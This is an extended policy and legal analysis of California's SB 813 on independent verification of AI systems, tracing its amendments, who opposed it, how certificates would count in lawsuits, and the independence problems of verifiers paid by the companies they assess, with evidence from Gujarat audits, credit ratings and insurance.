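The January 2026 rewrite met demands from both sides. It removed the shield, the change CITED and its allies had wanted most. It also replaced the Attorney General with a specialized commission, which answered one of the California Chamber of Commerce's complaints. IVOs could still certify AI products, but a certificate no longer created a presumption in court.

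TechNet then objected that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The complaint was reasonable, since the scheme was voluntary and had just lost its main reward. But restoring the shield would have revived the consumer groups' strongest objection.

The June version did the most to answer the complaint about private power, because a public commission would have written the standards and IVOs would have applied them. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, supported the bill for that reason. It wanted the state to set the outcomes and qualified experts to verify whether AI systems achieved them.

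Industry, however, had more to object to in a state commission with its own standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce doubted the expertise of the commission's seven members and asked whether the commission would have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires California agencies to give notice of proposed rules and consider public comments. The Chamber's worry about the commission was similar to the consumer groups' earlier worry that private bodies would make important rules without enough public control.

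TechNet's main objection in July was that California would add to a patchwork of conflicting state rules. The California Chamber of Commerce thought that small and medium-sized businesses would have the most trouble paying for several overlapping audits. Sen. Jerry McNerney replied, in his office's *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that California had to take the lead because the federal government would not.

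Like the trade associations, the California Department of Technology had doubts about the commission, warning that its recommendations could compete with the department's own work under SB 53. The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the scheme would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. Either concern could have contributed to McNerney's decision to drop the commission and its standards on August 24.

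Dropping them answered the California Chamber of Commerce's point about the seven members and much of TechNet's objection to California writing its own standards. The enacted law also answered the 2025 complaint about excluding industry by requiring GovOps to include engineers from competing AI companies in its working groups. The law does not mention the Administrative Procedure Act, but that act generally applies to state agencies' rules unless another law exempts them.

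### Whether AI auditing is ready

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, still opposed the bill after these changes. In *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter dated August 25, the alliance welcomed the removal of the commission but called the remaining scheme premature. California had not decided which uses of AI needed independent verification or what an audit should examine, and the alliance thought it should do so before choosing verifiers. Otherwise, the state might favor particular testing methods before anyone knew which ones worked.

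Supporters saw the same facts as a reason to pass the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wrote that there were no reliable standards for who was qualified to test advanced AI, and that SB 813 and AB 1405 would help fill the gap.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations had made a similar point in a letter opposing AB 1405. They called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards and too few resources for complex audits. The Assembly privacy committee inferred that the main obstacle to requiring audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who could conduct them and how.

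Together, these arguments could delay auditing indefinitely, because the state would need qualified auditors before it could require audits but would have to require audits before it could set auditors' qualifications. A voluntary scheme is a fairly cautious way to start. Still, the Business Software Alliance's warning about favoring immature methods is a good reason for GovOps to keep its first criteria flexible.

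The alliance also thought the bill's requirements for IVOs were too weak. An applicant would not need minimum experience, a record of similar work, accreditation from a recognized body or independent proof that its methods were sound. CITED and its allies had made a similar complaint about the 2025 bill. GovOps could add all four requirements to its criteria, but the law does not require it to.

The alliance noted that a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission had already published more than 20 international standards related to AI. It wanted a firmer commitment than the law's instruction to align with existing standards where practicable, because GovOps could still depart from international practice without explaining why. It also objected to the weight the bill would give undefined standards in lawsuits.

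The alliance favored requiring companies to run risk management programs and conduct impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI, instead of outside audits. In an impact assessment, a company identifies how its product might harm people and what it can do about those harms. Companies already use these assessments for privacy, and a law requiring them would bind every company it covered, which SB 813 would not. The weakness is that companies would be assessing themselves. Anthropic, which supported the final bill, argued that independent evaluators were needed to "check the homework" of AI developers.

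### Who kept opposing the bill

The Legislature's analyses list the organizations that opposed the bill at each stage:

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 | August 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consumer Attorneys of California, CITED, Children's Advocacy Institute, TechEquity** | Opposed | Opposed | Not listed | Not listed |
| **Chamber of Progress** | Opposed | Opposed | Not listed | Not listed |
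| **Electronic Frontier Foundation, Abundance Institute** | Not listed | Opposed | Not listed | Not listed |
| **California Chamber of Commerce** | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | Not listed |
| **TechNet** | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Not listed |
| **Valley Industry and Commerce Association** | Not listed | Not listed | Opposed | Not listed |
| **Business Software Alliance** | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Opposed |

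The lists are only a rough guide to the groups' views. An organization may disappear from a list because it is satisfied with the new version of the bill or because it did not write again about it. CalMatters' table still shows all of these groups as opponents, apparently because it combines positions from both years.

The January analysis still listed the consumer groups as opponents, although McNerney had removed the shield about three weeks earlier. Their names may have been left over from 2025. The analysis's section on costs also still described the Attorney General's role and the presumption of reasonable care, which had been removed too. By July, the consumer groups were no longer listed as opponents, but they had not joined the supporters. They may have stopped seeing the bill as a threat while still wanting mandatory regulation.

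The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technologies, first appear on the January list of opponents. The analysis does not give either group's reasons, and groups with such different aims may have had different objections.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Valley Industry and Commerce Association still opposed the bill when the Assembly Appropriations Committee considered it on August 5. None of the three appeared on the final Senate list of opponents, six days after McNerney removed the commission. The timing suggests that this change satisfied them, or at least made the bill less worth fighting.

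That left the Business Software Alliance as the only listed opponent on the day of the final votes. But OpenAI, which the alliance had named as a member in its August letter, endorsed the bill 15 days later.

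## What a certificate should count for in court

The consumer groups and the bill's supporters disagreed mainly about how far a certificate should protect a company that is sued. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's example of certified self-driving software, with a few invented details, is useful for comparing the rules. Suppose a developer sells the software to a company that runs a fleet of delivery vans. The fleet company's safety staff notice that the vans are slow to detect people crossing the road at night, and they tell the developer after six near misses. The developer starts investigating, but the fleet company keeps the vans on the road, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Her family sues both companies.

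The family's chances depend on which rule applies. The enacted law does not provide for certificates, so the last row assumes that both companies had been audited.

| | Negligence claim against the fleet company | Negligence claim against the developer | Strict liability claim against the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary California law** | Strong | Depends on how careful the developer was | Depends on whether the software was a defective product |
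| **March 2025 defense** | Fails unless the misconduct was intentional | Fails unless the misconduct was intentional | Fails |
| **May 2025 presumption** | Same as ordinary law | Family needs some evidence of carelessness, as it would anyway | Probably the same as ordinary law |
| **Enacted law** | Jury can consider the audit | Jury can consider the audit | Jury can probably consider the audit, which ordinary law might exclude |

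### The family's claims under ordinary law

California lets close relatives sue over a wrongful death. The family would have a strong negligence claim against the fleet company, because a careful company would have stopped using the vans at night until someone fixed the fault. The family could also ask for punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. The Civil Code allows them for a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety, but the family would need clear and convincing evidence that someone senior at the company was responsible.

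The negligence claim against the developer is harder to predict. The family might prove that the developer had skipped night-time tests or ignored the reports for months. But if the developer had tested the software thoroughly and was already working on a fix, a jury might decide that it had been careful enough.

A strict liability claim avoids that problem. Bystanders can bring one as well as buyers. The family would argue that software built into a van is part of a product, even if a chatbot might not count as a product. The California Supreme Court set out two ways to prove a defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a loader that injured its operator. The family could show that the van was less safe than an ordinary person would expect. Or it could show that the design caused the death, and the developer would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed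 its risks.

The claim against the developer matters because the fleet company might not be able to pay. If both companies were at fault, the family could generally recover all its financial losses from either one. But each would owe only its own share of the damages for the loss of the pedestrian's companionship.

A jury could consider a safety certificate even if SB 813 had never existed. In California, following an industry's usual practices is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof, because a whole industry can be careless. The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs then carried radios that could pick up weather forecasts, but the court held that these two should have had them.

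Consumer Attorneys of California relied on this principle when it opposed the bill. In its letter to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it added that courts could decide whether good MRO standards set the level of care the law requires. A demanding standard could therefore help the family if the developer had failed to meet it.

In this case, a certificate would help the developer more than the fleet company. It might show that outside experts had tested the software before the sale, but it would not explain why the fleet company ignored what its own staff saw later.

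### The March 2025 defense

Under the March 2025 text, either company could have defeated most of the family's claims by proving that the software had a valid certificate when the van hit the pedestrian. Neither evidence of carelessness nor proof of a defect would have mattered. The family might have disputed whether the certificate covered the software version in that van, especially if the fleet company was slow to install updates.

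As written, the defense would even have protected the MRO that approved the software. The committee's staff suggested that the Attorney General, who had designated the MRO, might be the only party left to sue. A suit against the Attorney General would probably have failed too, because California law generally protects public agencies from liability for granting licenses and similar approvals.

The family's best argument would have been the exception for intentional misconduct, which the bill did not define. The staff thought the exception would not help the family, even though the fleet company knew about the faults. But the staff also warned that companies would avoid looking for faults, which makes sense only if knowing about a fault could count against a company.

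California courts already use a similar term, "willful misconduct", which can cover people who knowingly expose others to probable serious injury without wanting to hurt them. A court might have read the bill's exception the same way and let the family sue the fleet company. The developer would probably have kept its protection, since it was investigating the problem.

The family could also have pointed out that the defense covered claims for "personal injury or property damage", while some California laws list wrongful death separately. The staff assumed that the defense applied to deaths, and a court would probably have agreed, because otherwise the companies would have had a defense if the pedestrian had survived with severe injuries but not if she had died.

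The defense could also have blocked lawsuits that other laws allowed. The staff gave the example of a certified companion chatbot that encourages its users to kill themselves. SB 243, a companion chatbot bill before the same committee, would have let a victim's family sue, but the certificate would have restricted that right.

### The May 2025 presumption

The May 2025 presumption of reasonable care protected only developers, so SB 813 would not have affected a suit by the family against the fleet company. The presumption would have given very little protection, although the California Senate Appropriations Committee's staff called it a "shield against liability".

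California's Evidence Code has two kinds of rebuttable presumption. One affects the burden of producing evidence, which is the duty to offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in your favor on a point. The other affects the burden of proof, which is the duty to persuade the jury, usually by showing that the point is more likely true than not.

The presumption that a mailed letter was received affects only the burden of producing evidence, so it disappears once the addressee testifies that the letter never came. But the presumption that a ceremonial marriage is valid affects the burden of proof, so a challenger has to persuade the court that the marriage is invalid, not just offer some evidence.

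SB 813 did not specify which kind of presumption it created. According to the May text on CalMatters, a plaintiff could overcome it by "the introduction of admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". That wording fits the weaker kind, like the one about letters. The developer could have argued for the stronger kind, which the Evidence Code uses for presumptions that serve a wider public policy. The bill's findings described such a policy, including more investment and safer AI. But a court would probably have given more weight to the specific wording on how to overcome the presumption.

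On that reading, the family would have needed very little evidence. The safety staff's messages about the near misses might have been enough, or an expert's testimony that a careful developer would have tested more at night. The jury would then have set the presumption aside in deciding whether the developer was careful, but it could still have considered the certificate as evidence.

The family would have needed evidence like this anyway. A plaintiff in a negligence case already has to produce evidence of carelessness and persuade the jury, so a presumption that the defendant was careful changes little. Even the stronger kind of presumption, which shifts the burden of proof, would have made little difference because the family already had that burden.

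The presumption could still have helped the developer before trial. A defendant that wants a California court to decide a case without a trial normally has to offer some evidence of its own, and cannot just point out that the plaintiff has none. A certificate would probably have met that requirement on the question of care, so the family would then have had to respond with its evidence.

The certificate could also have mattered if the van had driven onto a sidewalk in clear weather. Courts can presume negligence after the kind of accident that rarely happens without it, and the certificate would have created an opposing presumption.

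These advantages are modest compared with a complete defense. In practice, the bill lost most of its liability shield in May 2025, eight months before McNerney deleted the presumption.

### Strict liability under the presumption

The presumption probably would not have affected the family's strict liability claim, because reasonable care is not at issue in such a claim. The developer might have replied that the presumption applied in any civil action for personal injury or property damage, including one for strict liability. Even then, the jury could have presumed that the developer took reasonable care and still found that the software was not safe enough.

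The work behind the certificate might still have been useful evidence. In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2018), a case about a pickup truck that did not come with electronic stability control as standard, the California Supreme Court held that juries in design-defect cases may hear about industry practice if it helps them weigh the design's risks and benefits. A manufacturer cannot use it simply to show that it acted reasonably.

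By the same reasoning, the developer might have been able to show the jury an MRO's measurements of how often the software missed pedestrians, but the MRO's conclusion that the developer had exercised "heightened care" would have been less relevant.

This limitation would have made the presumption less valuable to developers. If courts increasingly treat AI software as a product, injured people will have less need to prove carelessness, and a presumption of care will protect developers less.

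### The January and June 2026 drafts

The January 2026 text had no rule about lawsuits, so a court would have treated an IVO's certificate like any other evidence.

That version might also have given the family new evidence. The text on CalMatters required an organization applying to become an IVO to propose measurable targets and a definition of acceptable risk. Suppose the IVO's target allowed the software to miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000, and the vans were missing one in 1,000. The family could have offered those figures as evidence that the vans were unsafe. The January text also covered companies that deploy AI, so an IVO would have had to look at the fleet company's care as well as the developer's.

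The June version dealt only with companies that failed to comply with one of the new commission's standards. Nobody would have been liable "solely" for that failure. This matters because California courts can presume that someone who broke a safety regulation was negligent, if the regulation was meant to prevent that kind of injury. Under the June text, the family could not have won just by showing that the software failed to meet a standard, but could have used the failure alongside other evidence.

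The June text had no equivalent rule for a company that had met a standard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added one in July by approving a clause making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

### What the enacted rule adds

In negligence cases, the clause mostly restates existing law. Under the Evidence Code, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to prove or disprove a disputed fact that matters to the case. An audit of the developer's safety controls would usually be relevant, but it would not be conclusive.

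Under the clause, the developer could not claim that an audit entitled it to win, and the family would have trouble arguing that the audit was irrelevant. The clause does not override the other rules of evidence. A judge could still exclude an audit that was likely to mislead the jury, and the developer might have to call the auditor as a witness if it wanted the jury to accept the audit's findings.

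The clause could make more difference in strict liability cases. It applies to any lawsuit alleging that a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of an AI system caused harm. Under *Kim*, a judge might exclude an audit if its only purpose was to show that the developer had behaved reasonably. The text does not settle whether the clause changes this. The developer could argue that the Legislature has now made such audits relevant. The family could reply that the clause does not specify what an audit is relevant to, so a judge should still ask whether it helps to show that the software was safe.

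The clause could also help the family, because it covers the fact that an audit took place, whatever the result. If an auditor had warned the developer about poor night-time detection, the family could use the warning to show that the developer knew of the danger. An audit of the fleet company might reveal that the company had a procedure for taking unsafe vans off the road but did not follow it.

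The July version covered only an audit "performed on the system or model", but the August 24 amendments removed those words, so an audit of a company's general controls can count even if the auditor never examined the driving software. This fits the enacted definition of a covered AI audit, which focuses on controls. But the family could reasonably tell the jury that such an audit was weak evidence of whether the vans could detect pedestrians.

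### Which standards count

The clause applies only if the audit followed a standard "identified" under the law. The July text used the word "published" instead, and would have required the commission to publish each of its standards online. The listing would have shown when the standard was adopted and last revised and, where applicable, the state law and type of AI it covered. A judge could have used it to check whether a standard was meant for driving software and whether it was in force at the time of the audit.

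The enacted law requires GovOps to publish its requirements and criteria for IVOs, but not a list of audit standards. In its August 25 letter, the Business Software Alliance objected that the bill did not specify who would identify a standard or how. It also asked how a court would decide whether a standard suited a particular AI system and the harm it had allegedly caused.

There are at least two plausible readings of which standards count. GovOps must "identify and consider" existing standards, including those from companies that develop AI, when it writes its criteria for IVOs. On a broad reading, every standard it considers would count, perhaps even the driving software developer's own guidelines. On a narrower reading, only those it formally selects after hearing from its working groups would count. GovOps could avoid much of the problem by publishing a list of the standards that count.

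Until it does, lawyers can dispute the point, but the stakes are lower than the Business Software Alliance suggested. Ordinary law already lets juries consider a relevant audit, whether or not the state has identified the standard the audit followed. The dispute would matter most where ordinary law might exclude the audit, as in some strict liability cases. It could also matter if jurors give more weight to a standard that seems to have the state's approval.

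### Whether companies will feel forced to get audits

The Business Software Alliance also argued that the clause could put "substantial practical pressure" on companies to get audits as a precaution against lawsuits. If one van company can show a jury an audit and its competitor cannot, the competitor may look careless. The alliance thought this could undermine the bill's promise that audits would be voluntary.

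It asked for the bill to make clear that three things could not independently establish negligence, fault or liability:

- not having an audit
- deciding not to hire an IVO
- failing to follow an identified standard

The enacted law deals directly with only the last of these, by ruling out liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard". The provision keeping audits voluntary prevents the state from using SB 813 to require one, but it does not stop a family's lawyer from asking a jury why the developer never had an audit. Both provisions were already in the text the alliance criticized, and the amendments of August 26, the day after its letter, did not add the other protections it wanted.

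The alliance was therefore right that the text does not rule out this argument. But lawyers could have made it before SB 813, just as they can ask why a company skipped a safety test. The new law may make the argument more persuasive by giving audits official recognition, but the family would still have to show that a careful developer would have had an audit, and that the audit would probably have led to a fix in time to save the pedestrian.

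An audit can leave a written record of faults, which a plaintiff could use if the company was slow to fix them. A company that expects a bad result might therefore prefer not to be audited.

### How much protection would attract developers

Underneath the legal arguments, the two sides disagree about how much protection developers need before they will pay for outside assessments. A developer has a financial reason to seek a certificate if the extra profit from customers' trust, plus the savings on lawsuits, exceeds the cost. The smallest reduction in lawsuit costs that would make the certificate worthwhile is therefore:

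(cost of certification − extra profit from customers' trust) ÷ expected cost of lawsuits

Suppose certification costs the van software's developer $900,000 a year and brings in $500,000 in extra profit. If the developer expects lawsuits to cost $4 million a year, the certificate has to reduce that cost by only $400,000, or 10%, to pay for itself. A complete defense would give the developer far more than it needs to justify certification. If the extra profit rose to $900,000, certification would pay for itself without any legal protection.

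For a small company that makes a scheduling app, by contrast, certification might not be worthwhile even if it came with complete immunity. If certification costs $300,000 and brings in $150,000, and the company's expected lawsuit costs are only $100,000, it would still lose $50,000 by getting certified. A cheaper assessment would do more to attract that company than stronger legal protection.

These figures are invented, but they show what the two sides would need to measure. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff thought trust might be enough of a reward. The March 2025 bill's own findings partly supported that view, stating that following established standards "confers a strong market advantage". If so, the case for a liability shield was weaker.

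Fathom also emphasized market advantage more after the shield was removed. In a letter reproduced by CalMatters, it supported a 2026 version and argued that companies verified by an IVO would gain an edge over competitors. TechNet's complaint that the January version offered weak incentives suggests otherwise. Anthropic's strong support for the final bill shows that at least one leading developer would back the scheme without a shield. But backing a law costs less than paying for regular assessments, and Anthropic may have more to gain from public trust than a small company does.

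Better evidence could come from what companies do once GovOps starts designating IVOs. If many developers hire them without a shield, the staff's view will look right. It would help to know which developers did so, and whether customers, insurers or fear of lawsuits prompted them. IVOs do not have to name their clients in their annual reports, so GovOps or outside researchers might have to survey companies.

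Insurance prices would be another useful measure. If insurers charge audited companies 10% less for the same coverage, that would suggest audits already reduce the expected cost of claims under ordinary law. Researchers could also compare California with states that adopt different liability rules, or study whether Ohio's 2018 law on data breaches led more businesses to adopt recognized security programs.

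Anyone evaluating the scheme would have to look at injuries as well as participation. Strong liability protection might persuade nearly every maker of driving software to get a certificate, but if their vans still hit as many pedestrians per mile as before, injured people would have given up their claims without getting safer streets in return.

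## Whether verifiers paid by the companies they assess can be independent

No version of SB 813 would have stopped AI developers from choosing and paying their own verifier. A verifier that wants their business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that fails one verifier's tests can go to another. In April 2025, the staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee called this "an inherent conflict of interest" and warned that verifiers competing for clients might lower their standards in "a race to the bottom".

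In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston and is a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, made the same criticism of private verification in general. SB 813 had lost its liability shield in January and became law six weeks after the essay appeared, but the essay describes it as a failed bill that offered a shield. Weil's point about payment still applies to the enacted law.

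Supporters of private verification expect governments to revoke the licenses of lax verifiers. Weil replied that a government able to second-guess verifiers' technical judgments would have much less need for them. This is a good reason not to rely on supervision alone, but a state can still check a verifier by retesting a small sample of its clients' products, which takes fewer experts than testing them all.

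### Why repeat business matters

Suppose Alder, the invented nonprofit that assesses medical AI, has ten clients of equal size. Each pays $100,000 a year more than the work costs, and Alder expects to keep each one for another four years. If Alder gives Marlow's insulin app a bad report and Marlow leaves, Alder loses $400,000. If Alder gives the app a good report it doesn't deserve, and GovOps finds out and ends Alder's designation, Alder might lose all ten clients, or $4 million. Alder would therefore make more money on average by being lenient if the chance of getting caught is below 10%.

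On these assumptions, a verifier with *n* equal clients gains from being lenient to one of them if the chance of getting caught is below 1/*n*. That threshold is 2% with fifty clients and 50% with two. This is a problem for verifiers of the most advanced models, because only a few companies build them.

The calculation leaves out honesty and professional pride, which may matter a lot at a nonprofit. But it also overstates the penalty under the enacted law, because an auditor that loses its IVO designation can keep working without it.

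### Independence rules in each version

The March 2025 text set no threshold in its test of independence, and the MRO checked its own independence in an annual self-audit. That audit had to cover the MRO's board, resources and funding, and how far it included civil society in its work. An MRO that depended on one large developer would have had to report this, but it would also have decided for itself whether its independence had suffered. The text had no rules on fees.

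The May 2025 amendments added disclosures about directors, donors and certification income. These would have helped outsiders spot an MRO that relied heavily on a few clients, but would not by themselves have ended that reliance. The amendments set only a minimum, so the Attorney General could have gone further and banned certain relationships.

The official summary of the January 2026 rewrite, on CalMatters, no longer mentions these rules. The criteria for becoming an IVO did not cover conflicts of interest until the Assembly privacy committee's amendments in July.

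The chaptered text bars payment that depends on the result and limits the fees of an independent verification organization (IVO) to "reasonable market rates". The IVO should have no "operational or management dependence" on the companies it assesses and should be free from their control when it reaches its conclusions. Contracts can help, for instance by barring a company from editing the IVO's report.

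These terms rule out the crudest arrangements, such as a bonus for a good result or an IVO run by Marlow's own managers. The limit to market rates should also stop a company from hiding a bonus in an inflated fee, although a market rate will be hard to identify while there are so few AI auditors. There is no minimum fee, so a company could still choose a verifier that charges too little to do the job properly.

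Repeat business remains a threat to independence. Marlow would owe Alder this year's fee whatever the result, but it could hire another verifier next year. GovOps must consider whether an IVO's financial relationships affect its judgment, so it could treat heavy reliance on one client as a conflict of interest. But the IVO's annual report may not reveal such reliance, because the IVO initially decides which funding changes are relevant to its independence.

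Under AB 1405's own rules, registered auditors may not conduct a covered audit if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not seek or accept a job with a client while working on its audit. Earlier versions, which CalMatters summarizes, barred such jobs for 12 months after an audit and stopped auditors from assessing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final summary includes neither waiting period. The 2025 version also banned financial interests in a client, except for the audit fee, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*.

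| Route to leniency | March 2025 | May 2025 | Enacted laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Higher fee for a good result** | No rule | Left to the Attorney General's rules | Barred for IVOs |
| **Directors or donors from AI companies** | Attorney General considers them; no threshold | MRO must report them | GovOps considers conflicts; IVO reports relevant funding changes |
| **Client controls the verifier** | Part of the general independence test | Same, plus any rule the Attorney General adds | Counts against designation |
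| **Hope of repeat business** | Open | Open, but certification income is disclosed | Open, unless GovOps limits reliance on one client |
| **Client shops for an easy verifier** | Open | Baseline requirements for plans might limit it | Open, but a good result brings less legal protection |
| **Auditor hopes for a job with the client** | No rule | Left to the Attorney General's rules | No job-seeking during a covered audit |

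### Fathom's interest in becoming a verifier

At the start of their analysis, the Senate committee's staff described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO", or verifier. If the Attorney General had designated it, Fathom would have had few competitors and could have charged developers for certificates under a law it had sponsored.

Fathom's refusal of corporate donations answers only part of this concern, because an MRO's income from developers would have come as fees, which a rule about donations does not cover. Fathom's interest was a good reason for legislators to want independence rules that did not depend on the sponsor's assurances. It does not show that the scheme was bad, since people who believe in an idea often want to try it themselves.

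Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* acknowledges that AI auditing has no equivalent of the independence rules for financial auditors, and that many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies they might assess. It quotes Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, who thinks people will always doubt the impartiality of a "pay-for-play business" and wants accreditation bodies to oversee the auditors. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation company, told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator was "nearly impossible" for now.

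Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes another safeguard, in which the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are "three separate entities". Under SB 813's March 2025 text, MROs would have both set the requirements and tested products against them. The enacted law still does not fully separate the two roles, because an IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods.

### The Gujarat experiment

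The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial of 473 factories, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

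The 240 factories in the control group chose and paid their auditors as usual. For the other 233, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if those checks showed that their readings were accurate.

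Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot) in the air, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. Many auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at factories that had not chosen them, so removing dishonest firms would not have been enough to solve the problem.

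The factories with assigned auditors also cut their pollution modestly, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment for its environmental audits.

### The record of credit rating agencies

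Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) notes that this arrangement has lasted despite long-standing concern that it inflates ratings.

The most notorious failure came before the 2008 financial crisis. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis. Poor models and collapsing house prices also contributed to the downgrades, so the figure does not measure the effect of payment alone.

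An earlier change isolates that effect better. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings on average while it was the only one charging issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

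More competition does not seem to have improved credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults. This is evidence against expecting competition alone to raise standards among verifiers.

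Secrecy may make the problem worse. According to the Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?*, a 2024 paper by the association of US state insurance regulators suggested that private ratings averaged 2.74 notches higher than public ones (one notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A-minus). The association retracted the paper after a backlash from private lenders and newer rating agencies, so the exact figure should be treated with caution.

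Reforms of issuer-paid credit ratings have had limited success. The Securities and Exchange Commission made some issuers share their data with rating agencies they had not hired, hoping that those agencies would publish second opinions. *Dealers should pay for credit ratings*, an opinion article in the financial trade publication GlobalCapital, calls the rule a disappointment because agencies had little interest in working for free. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would have assigned agencies to certain securities, but the final law required only a study, and the commission never set up the board.

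### How far this evidence applies to AI

AI developers would choose and pay their verifiers, much as factories and bond issuers did, so the same pressures are likely to arise. The Gujarat results suggest that licensing auditors is not enough if their clients can replace them.

Gujarat's remedy is harder to apply to AI. A second team can measure a factory's smoke and compare it with a legal limit. AI systems change often and can respond differently to the same prompt, and most risks have no agreed limit. If GovOps retested Tally and got a worse result than Alder did, Alder might reply that it had used a different but equally reasonable test. Gujarat also had enough qualified auditors to assign them at random. Its factories had to accept an audit, whereas a developer in California could decline to take part if it disliked its assigned verifier.

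The comparison with credit ratings is weaker for the enacted law than for the 2025 bill. Financial rules barred many investors from buying bonds without high ratings, so a good rating was valuable even if nobody believed it. The 2025 bill's certificate would have worked in a similar way because it came with a liability shield. Under the enacted law, the value of an IVO's approval depends much more on whether customers trust it, which gives IVOs some reason to protect their reputations.

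Customers have more reason to want a strict verifier for some products than for others. Weil cites Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical goods for their manufacturers. He thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it could burn. Hospitals likewise have good reasons to want an honest assessment of an insulin app. But if an advanced model attacks another company's computers, the victim may have no connection with the developer or its customers, so customers will not press as hard for a strict verifier.

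### Mandatory insurance as an alternative

Weil would require developers of frontier AI to carry liability insurance and let insurers do the verifying. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risks would have to pay the resulting claims, and one that overestimated them would lose the client to a rival. Insurers could hire the same specialists that an independent verification organization (IVO) would, or pay an independent firm to do the testing. The developer would have no immunity from lawsuits.

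Weil points out that fire insurers backed the creation of UL in 1894 because they needed honest information about electrical hazards. Car insurers also fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well vehicles avoid hitting pedestrians.

Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay their claims, but it would not have to judge which models were safe. Weil expects insurers to cope with the lack of past data by charging more when a developer's risks are unclear, as they did with early satellites and nuclear reactors. Policies would run for a year, and a major change, such as training a new frontier model, would trigger a new assessment.

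He accepts that the plan would not work by itself for the worst catastrophes, because an insurer that would go bankrupt anyway has no more at stake than a paid auditor. For those risks he wants public oversight, disclosure of insurers' assessments, and liability for false ones. He also suggests that all frontier developers could share the cost of a disaster that one of them caused, as nuclear plant operators do.

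Some evidence suggests that insurers can judge rare risks. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected about one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had estimated one for every 20,000 years. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that would benefit from more demand for AI insurance, though he finished the research before joining it.

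Trout also describes how insurance can go wrong. An insured company may take more risks because someone else will pay for them, and an insurer may find that spending on lawyers saves it more money than spending on safety. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victims, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This may have lowered the insurers' bills, but the victims learned less about how to prevent another attack.

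Insurers also need reliable information. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that they often cannot see which models their clients use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed verification strong enough to make clients safer rather than just charge them for their risks.

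This is a serious objection to replacing verifiers with insurers, but it also suggests how the two could work together. If Marlow's insurer hired Alder to test Tally, Alder would have to satisfy a client that loses money when a test misses a fault. Marlow could still look for an insurer with easier tests, but that insurer would be risking its own money.

Trout and his colleague Rajiv Dattani favor a mutual insurer, which AI companies would own together. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that the insurer enforce safety standards, review incidents and pay for shared research. Each company would have a financial reason to watch the others, since it would share their losses. But the companies might agree on standards that suited them all, so outsiders would still need a way to check the insurer's work.

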